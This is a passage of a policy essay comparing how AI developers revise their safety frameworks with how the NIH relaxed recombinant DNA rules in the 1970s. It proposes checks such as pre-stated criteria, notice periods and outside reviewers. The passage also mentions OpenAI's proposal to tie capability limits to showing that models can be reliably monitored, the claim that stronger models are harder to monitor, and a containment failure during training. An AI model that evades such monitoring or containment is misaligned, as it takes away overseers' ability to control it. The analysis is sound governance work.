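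The precedent justifies asking for evidence. In 2019 OpenAI had a list of misuses it could imagine, and its partners had to find out whether GPT-2 was capable of them. By the time OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Cyber, it had evidence from the Hugging Face breach and its own tests of Astra. The error Clark describes, imagining a misuse and assuming it was close, doesn't apply to an attack that has already worked.

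Clark's warning about scale and timing still applies, because OpenAI could be right about what GPT-6 Cyber can do but wrong about how much harm a wider release would cause, or how soon.

### Asilomar and the guidelines of 1976

In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice DNA from one organism into the DNA of another, producing recombinant DNA. They usually put it into *Escherichia coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to use DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents. Colleagues feared that bacteria carrying such genes might escape from a laboratory and spread cancer, so he postponed the experiment.

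In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists asked researchers everywhere to hold off on certain recombinant DNA experiments until someone had assessed the hazards. They had no evidence that anyone had been harmed. In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume if laboratories matched their precautions to the estimated danger, and that the riskiest experiments should wait.

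The organisers recognised that these estimates were guesses. In their summary of the meeting, they wrote that research might show many of the hazards to be less serious or less likely than they suspected. They had set the rules cautiously and expected to relax them, as the safety-margin model describes.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research, issued guidelines in June 1976. Like a modern safety framework, they linked each type of experiment to required precautions. They set four levels of physical containment, from ordinary good laboratory practice to sealed facilities for deadly germs. Researchers could also use weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside the laboratory. The guidelines banned six kinds of experiment, including making bacteria that produce powerful toxins. Researchers at institutions that took NIH money had to follow the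 guidelines, but private companies did not.

### An experiment designed to find the danger

Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin, virologists at the NIH, tested one of the central fears about recombinant DNA, that bacteria could carry a tumour virus into an animal in a dangerous form. They chose polyoma, a virus that infects mice very easily and can cause tumours in newborn hamsters. Working in a maximum-containment laboratory, they and their colleagues spliced its DNA into weakened *E. coli*. They then gave the bacteria to mice by mouth or injection and checked whether the mice became infected.

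The results, published in *Science* in 1979, were mostly reassuring. Live bacteria carrying a single copy of the viral DNA did not infect the mice. But some of the recombinant material caused infection when the team injected it, particularly when it contained two joined copies of the viral DNA. Even then, it was far less infectious than the virus itself. In later tests, some purified recombinant DNA also caused tumours in hamsters. The biologists Barbara Rosenberg and Lee Simon argued in *Nature* that people were giving too much weight to the reassuring results.

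The experiment was still much more informative than a search for accidents. Rowe and Martin had deliberately created the conditions for harm and knew what it would look like, so a negative result was evidence of safety. But they tested only one virus in weakened strains of one bacterium, which provided little evidence about toxins or about genes that might make other microbes more dangerous.

### How the NIH relaxed the rules

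The NIH published a proposed revision of its recombinant DNA guidelines in July 1978, and the government held a public hearing on it in September. The final version came out in December and took effect in January 1979. It lowered the required containment for many experiments and exempted others from the guidelines.

The revision also set out how the NIH could make further changes. Before making a major change, the NIH had to announce the proposal, invite comments and take advice from a committee that met in public. The committee now included more people from outside the field, such as specialists in law and public health. The director then had to find that the change posed no significant risk to health or the environment. The NIH relaxed the rules again in 1980 and several times after that, but kept strict precautions for work with dangerous organisms.

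This history counts against Clark's claim that governments don't give back power. It is a limited counterexample, because the guidelines were conditions on NIH grants and Congress never made them law.

Rowe and Martin published their main results two months after the first looser rules took effect. That 1978 revision rested more on other evidence. Studies had found that K-12, the laboratory strain of *E. coli*, survived poorly in the human gut. In 1977 biologists discovered that animal genes are often split into pieces that bacteria can't join together, so an animal gene would often not work in a bacterium. The same year, experts at a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, concluded that splicing DNA into K-12 would not turn it into an epidemic germ.

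### Wright's argument about interests

Susan Wright, a historian of science, thinks this evidence explains only part of the change. In *Molecular Politics* (1994), a history of the policy in the United States and Britain, she argues that interests shaped which hazards people examined and how they reported the results. Several bills to regulate the research were before Congress in 1977, and many biologists organised against them. Companies were starting to invest in the technology, and each country worried about falling behind the others.

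Her best example is Falmouth, where experts broadly agreed that K-12 was unlikely to cause an epidemic. They were less sure whether it could pass its new genes to hardier bacteria, or harm an individual laboratory worker without spreading. Supporters of the research publicised the agreement about epidemics as if it were a general finding of safety. The policy debate also paid little attention to industrial production and weapons, which an experiment on accidental escape could not have addressed.

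Wright's account shows how people can relax a rule on real evidence and still be biased, if they mostly investigate questions whose answers are likely to help them. It doesn't show that the rules on recombinant DNA became too loose. Laboratories and drug factories have since used recombinant bacteria on an enormous scale for decades without causing the feared epidemic. This is a much longer and more demanding test than OpenAI's nine months of monitoring, though the precautions that remained may have helped prevent an epidemic.

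### What separates the two cases

Biologists could often study a hazard without causing the harm they feared. They could feed altered bacteria to mice in a sealed laboratory, and results for the K-12 strain of E. coli stayed useful because laboratories kept using that strain. OpenAI could test whether readers believed GPT-2's text, but it could not test in isolation what propagandists would do with the model. Most of what it learned about the harm from release came after the release, when it could no longer take the model back.

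The two decisions also differed in scope. OpenAI decided what to do with a single model, and nothing it learned implied that GPT-3 or GPT-4 would be safe. The NIH relaxed standing rules for whole classes of experiment, so researchers could proceed without a new investigation each time. A capability threshold is more like the NIH's rules because it applies to models that don't exist yet. But the developer has less evidence for relaxing it than the NIH had, since each new model may behave differently from the last.

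The GPT-2 case therefore supports a modest loosening. A developer that applied safeguards to a model as a precaution can reasonably lift them for that model if it later finds that the model gives attackers little help. Claude Opus 4 might qualify if a larger laboratory trial confirmed the first one. The GPT-2 case also supports the developers' claim that restricting a model achieves less once others offer an equivalent. It does not justify raising a threshold for stronger models, and the misuses that Clark saw arrive with later systems are a reason for caution.

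The recombinant DNA case supports more extensive relaxation, but on stricter terms. The NIH had biological reasons to think some of the feared accidents were unlikely, and it published its proposals while people could still object. None of the twelve changes that loosened the developers' frameworks rested on comparable evidence about danger. The NIH guidelines are also a weak precedent for Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause. The NIH mostly reduced precautions for experiments it had come to consider safer, whereas Anthropic still thought models with the most dangerous abilities would need roughly the old safeguards.

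Both cases are famous partly because they ended well, so they are weak evidence of how often early caution proves unnecessary. A fair estimate would have to include technologies that people treated as safe too soon.

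## How a revision could be shown to rest on evidence

Critics and developers agree that some revisions are justified, but outsiders can't observe a company's motives, so they need another way to tell whether a revision is justified or merely convenient. In 1978 the NIH published its proposals, heard objections and required its director to make a finding about risk. AI developers have adopted parts of a similar procedure, legislators have required other parts, and critics have asked for more.

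### Saying in advance what would move a threshold

A developer could publish, next to each threshold, the results that would lead it to raise the threshold and those that would lead it to lower it. This would make it harder for the developer to treat whatever it finds as a reason to loosen the threshold. Conservation of expected evidence requires listing both kinds of result, because if a result would support raising the threshold, failing to find that result must be some evidence against raising it.

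The rule for revising a threshold also has to account for the chance that the test misses a real effect. Suppose a developer promises to raise its threshold for biological weapons unless a trial finds a statistically significant benefit from using the model. The trial by Hong and colleagues had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. With a trial like that, the developer would loosen its policy 64% of the time even if the model did double the odds. It would do better to raise the threshold only if the trial ruled out a benefit above a stated size.

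The developer could also publish how likely it thinks each outcome is. In the earlier illustration, an honest developer with a shrinking safety margin had an 83% chance of loosening each time, so five loosenings in a row were unremarkable. If a developer announced a 30% chance each time and then loosened five times in a row, which would have a probability of 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%, its critics would have a strong case. Such estimates would also help people judge how far to rely on a promise, which readers of Anthropic's policy couldn't do in the year before the company dropped the pause.

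Developers have some reason to hesitate before setting detailed conditions in advance. In version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic says it can't yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards will then be needed. Karnofsky has very little confidence that he could define in advance when a company should pause alone, because the answer depends on the politics of the day and on whom the evidence would persuade. He has a private document about the circumstances that he thinks would call for a pause, and in February 2026 he said he might adapt it for publication. Even unpublished, it could serve as a check if he left a dated copy with someone outside the company.

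No list made in advance would cover all the evidence that could justify a revision. OpenAI had not said beforehand that a break-in at another company would change its rules on training, and it was right to change them anyway. Requiring companies to name the evidence in advance therefore makes sense only for revisions that loosen the rules.

Anthropic has a related rule aimed at convenient revisions. It may change its Frontier Safety Roadmap, but it will "strive to avoid" revising the goals "in a less ambitious direction simply because we are unable to achieve them". The rule covers only the Roadmap's goals, not the capability thresholds. The word "simply" also weakens the rule, since a company that can't reach a goal can usually find a second reason to prefer another one. Version 3.0 would have been hard to judge under this rule, because Anthropic had such a second reason in its rivals' behaviour.

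### Notice before a weakening

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected when Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard just before relying on it. In a forum discussion, he proposed a norm that companies shouldn't substantially weaken a policy right as they are applying it. He argued that much of the point of publishing a policy is to let people comment on it and press for a better one, and a last-minute change gives them no time. He accepted that a reasonable company might sometimes make such a change, but thought people should consider it somewhat bad by default, particularly if the company doesn't explain it well.

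Another participant had defended late changes, arguing that when nobody understands a risk far ahead of time, a company may see it more clearly as the decision approaches, and even an unbiased company could then conclude that a lower standard is enough. This participant was fairly sympathetic to Greenblatt's reply, and suggested that each policy should set a public comment period before a change takes effect, which might help even if it were short.

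A comment period would expose weak arguments while the company could still correct them. It would do less to restrain a patient company, which could announce a convenient change months early and ignore the replies. Greenblatt's norm would not have stopped version 3.0, for example, because no model had yet triggered the promise to pause. Karnofsky had gathered private comments on drafts of that version, but Anthropic published it on the day it took effect. Anthropic can still do this, because it promises only to publish a change by the date it takes effect.

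Developers shouldn't have to give notice before tightening a policy. A 30-day wait before adding safeguards would have been longer than the 25 days OpenAI took to settle Astra's rating.

A notice period that applied only to loosening a policy would make loosening harder than tightening, which Karnofsky partly resists. He wants some friction, but at least somewhat less than he met over version 3.0. He says it should be hard to change good policies for bad reasons, without making every policy change hard. A slow internal process delays good and bad revisions alike, and the public learns nothing from the delay. A month of open comment might well take less effort than Anthropic's year of internal work, and outsiders would learn more from it.

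### Published reasons and the law

Anthropic's changelog makes it much easier to criticise the company. Without a complete changelog, an outsider has to compare the old and new texts line by line, as Stein-Perlman did with OpenAI's framework. Having to explain a change can also affect decisions before publication. Karnofsky recalls that after Anthropic wrote a public report on its ASL-3 safeguards, staff who were considering a change often pointed out that they would have to justify it in the next update. He liked this pressure because it discouraged changes that increased risk but didn't forbid them.

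But a company can give a reason without giving evidence, as Anthropic did for most of its loosenings.

California's Senate Bill 53 makes part of this practice a legal duty. A large developer that materially changes its safety framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It must also review the framework at least once a year, and it may not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance with the framework. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation. The law doesn't require the justification to include evidence about risk. Because the 30 days begin when the company makes the change, the public may not learn that a framework has been loosened until after the change takes effect.

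Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to reassess their frameworks at least every 12 months and to record how and why they changed them. They must send each update to the EU's AI Office within five business days of confirming it, but the public may see only a summary. They also agree to keep their frameworks at least state of the art, which gives the office some grounds for objecting to a weaker one.

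These duties may not apply to the policies people argue about most. Anthropic handles legal requirements such as California's in separate compliance documents. OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework for the same purpose and still bases its internal practice on the Preparedness Framework. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic has shown it will write one document for the law and another "for real". If regulators treat only the compliance document as the legal framework, a company could weaken its voluntary policy without having to justify the change to anyone.

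Illinois has passed a law that requires audits, unlike California's. An audit can show whether a company followed its framework, but a company could pass by relaxing a requirement first and then following the relaxed version. The review that Anthropic commissions about once a year has the same limitation, and it covers the company's main procedures but not whether the results were good. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that the law also require regular risk reports and at least one qualified independent evaluator.

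### Reviewers without a stake

An outside reviewer with access to a company's data could check whether the evidence supports the published reason for a revision. In the review that Version 3.0 describes, the reviewer receives a nearly complete copy of a Risk Report and has 30 days to comment publicly on its reasoning, its conclusions and whatever Anthropic has cut from the public version. The reviewing organisation can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the people doing the work can't have family or romantic ties to Anthropic's staff.

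Under this procedure, however, reviewers examine Risk Reports, not amendments to the policy. A Risk Report must discuss changes to the company's safeguards and any goals the company missed, so a reviewer could criticise a loosening afterwards. But no outsider has to approve a new threshold before it takes effect. The policy also requires the review only when a report covers a "highly capable" model and has significant redactions.

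Karnofsky gives several reasons for not requiring external review sooner. A reviewer could be unfair, and Anthropic would struggle to defend itself because it can't discuss confidential details in public. Impartial reviewers are also hard to find. Many Anthropic employees share social circles with AI safety researchers and could become major donors to the nonprofits best qualified to do the work. He thinks government agencies are unlikely to want to comment publicly on individual companies. He hopes that a firm obligation later will push Anthropic to practise now and show potential reviewers that there will be demand. He also concedes that the requirement should ideally start somewhat earlier, and partly blames lack of time for the delay.

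The worry about donations is serious, and Anthropic's stock-market debut in November 2026 has probably made it worse by making some employees richer. But it is a reason to fund reviewers another way, and hardly a reason to do without them. Karnofsky's worry about unfair reviewers also applies to companies, because the public has just as little chance of checking a company's confidential evidence when the company is being unfair.

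Recent experience suggests that outsiders can produce useful evidence. METR examined Anthropic's internal data, interviewed staff and estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. That estimate concerns the overall pace of progress, but it can't show whether a model has crossed Anthropic's threshold for AI research, which compares progress with the years from 2018 to 2024. Access may be the harder problem. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to let evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, but Mowshowitz says they have given less in practice, partly to protect their intellectual property.

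### Using the escape clause openly

A company that wants to relax a requirement because of its rivals could leave the policy as it is and announce that it is setting the requirement aside. METR's escape clause worked this way. Readers would then know that the company's view of the danger had not changed. If the company rewrites the policy instead, readers have to work out how much of the change comes from competition and how much from what the company has learned, as they did with version 3.0.

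Karnofsky considered keeping the old policy until Anthropic had to invoke its clause, and he doesn't think that would have been obviously wrong. His main practical objection is that staff would have had two incompatible plans: a Roadmap of achievable goals and a list of requirements he thought they couldn't meet. Anthropic would have had to tell them loudly to follow the Roadmap, which would have undone much of the benefit of waiting. He also didn't expect the announcement to alarm anyone.

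If he is right about the public's reaction, the clause would do little to bring about regulation, but it would still have changed when Anthropic could relax its promise. Anthropic concedes in the new policy that the situation it fears, in which careless rivals set the pace, "has not yet arisen". It relaxed its promise because it expected that situation, but the clause would have required it to wait until the situation arose.

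Version 3.0 keeps part of the admission that METR wanted. Anthropic promises to say when it thinks its models pose significant risks, even if they add little to the danger from other companies' models. A reader of its Risk Reports could therefore learn that the company was going ahead despite serious danger.

A developer can still amend its policy when that is easier than invoking the clause. To prevent this, it could promise to invoke the clause whenever it loosens its policy because of rivals, and to amend thresholds only when its view of the risk changes.

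### The proposals of 30 November 2026

All these procedures leave the company to write its own policy. On 30 November 2026, the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic separately proposed rules that would apply to every leading developer.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the limits could change as safeguards improve and as people become more capable. Before passing each threshold, developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards. For the first threshold, they would have to show that they could reliably monitor what a model does. Infocom reports that OpenAI chose this criterion because it has found that more capable models are harder to monitor. Eight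 days earlier, Pachocki had asked developers to agree on the improvements in monitoring that each threshold would require.

This comes close to saying in advance what would move a threshold, but both changes OpenAI mentions would raise the limits. A balanced rule would also lower them if, for example, monitoring missed things that developers expected it to catch.

OpenAI wants to base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If a model gives probabilities p₁, p₂, … p_N to the N pieces of text that actually come next, its perplexity is

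(p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N).

A model that gave every correct piece of text a probability of 1/8 would have a perplexity of 8, and a lower perplexity means better prediction. Pachocki acknowledges that laboratories can't easily compare their figures. One difficulty is that they divide text into pieces of different lengths. Suppose one model has a perplexity of 8 on pieces averaging four characters, and another has a perplexity of 6 on pieces averaging three. The first model predicts the text better despite its higher perplexity, because its uncertainty in bits, the usual unit of information, is log₂8 / 4 = 0.75 per character, while the second's is log₂6 / 3 = 0.86.

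Perplexity also fails to capture the gains models make by reasoning step by step, so a developer could stay within the limit while its models became more dangerous. OpenAI has published its own perplexity figures, but it calculated them with internal code, so nobody outside the company can verify them. A shared limit would need a shared test run by someone other than the developers.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed five principles for legislation. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describes them in detail:

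- Developers would have to assess the risks when they begin training a new frontier model and when they begin using it internally, as well as before releasing it. They would also have to disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or auditors they authorise, would test models. The authorities could stop a company from training, using or releasing one that posed an unacceptable risk.
- Independent evaluators would work inside each company with access similar to an employee's.
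- A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one, and the regulator could extend the wait.
- The authorities could block a model that reached a set level of ability without meeting the matching standards of safety and security.

The last of these resembles an if-then commitment that the company can't rewrite. It would deal with convenient revisions by companies more directly than anything else proposed so far. The regulator would still have to revise the levels, and governments face pressures too. Wright found that competition between countries influenced the rules on recombinant DNA, and Amodei worries about authoritarian states building powerful AI first. He would let American states go further than federal law in most areas, which gives some protection against a weak federal regulator. Mowshowitz supports mandatory risk assessments but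 doubts that anyone can specify them well enough to stop an unwilling company from gaming them.

### Testing a loosening and a tightening

Anthropic's decision in May 2025 to exclude more insiders from the threats covered by its ASL-3 security standard does badly on most of these tests. Anthropic made the change just before a launch and named no new evidence, though it published its reasons. Greenblatt found them somewhat dubious, at least where they concerned AI research, and pointed out that they didn't explain the timing. The policy didn't require an outsider to examine them. An independent reviewer could at least have asked how likely an employee was to attempt a theft. The escape clause doesn't apply, because Anthropic didn't justify the change by what its rivals were doing.

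None of this proves the change was wrong, but Anthropic could easily have handled it better. If it had proposed the narrower standard in version 2.1, more than six weeks earlier, critics could have responded before the launch.

OpenAI's stricter handling of training after the Hugging Face breach rests much more clearly on evidence. The company saw containment fail, explained what had gone wrong and changed the practices that had allowed it. It hadn't said in advance that such an event would lead to new safeguards, but a revision that tightens safeguards doesn't need that protection.

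A company can have selfish reasons for tightening too. OpenAI cites the competitive disadvantage of pausing its training in September as an argument for common standards, which would also bind its rivals. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced a delay to its next model, according to WPXI. Share prices move for many reasons, but a delay is not necessarily a sacrifice. In OpenAI's case, the breach justified stricter containment regardless of what the company stood to gain from it.

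The weak point is that OpenAI has not published its rewritten framework. Until it does, it could relax the new safeguards without a changelog entry, a notice period or, perhaps, a justification under California law.
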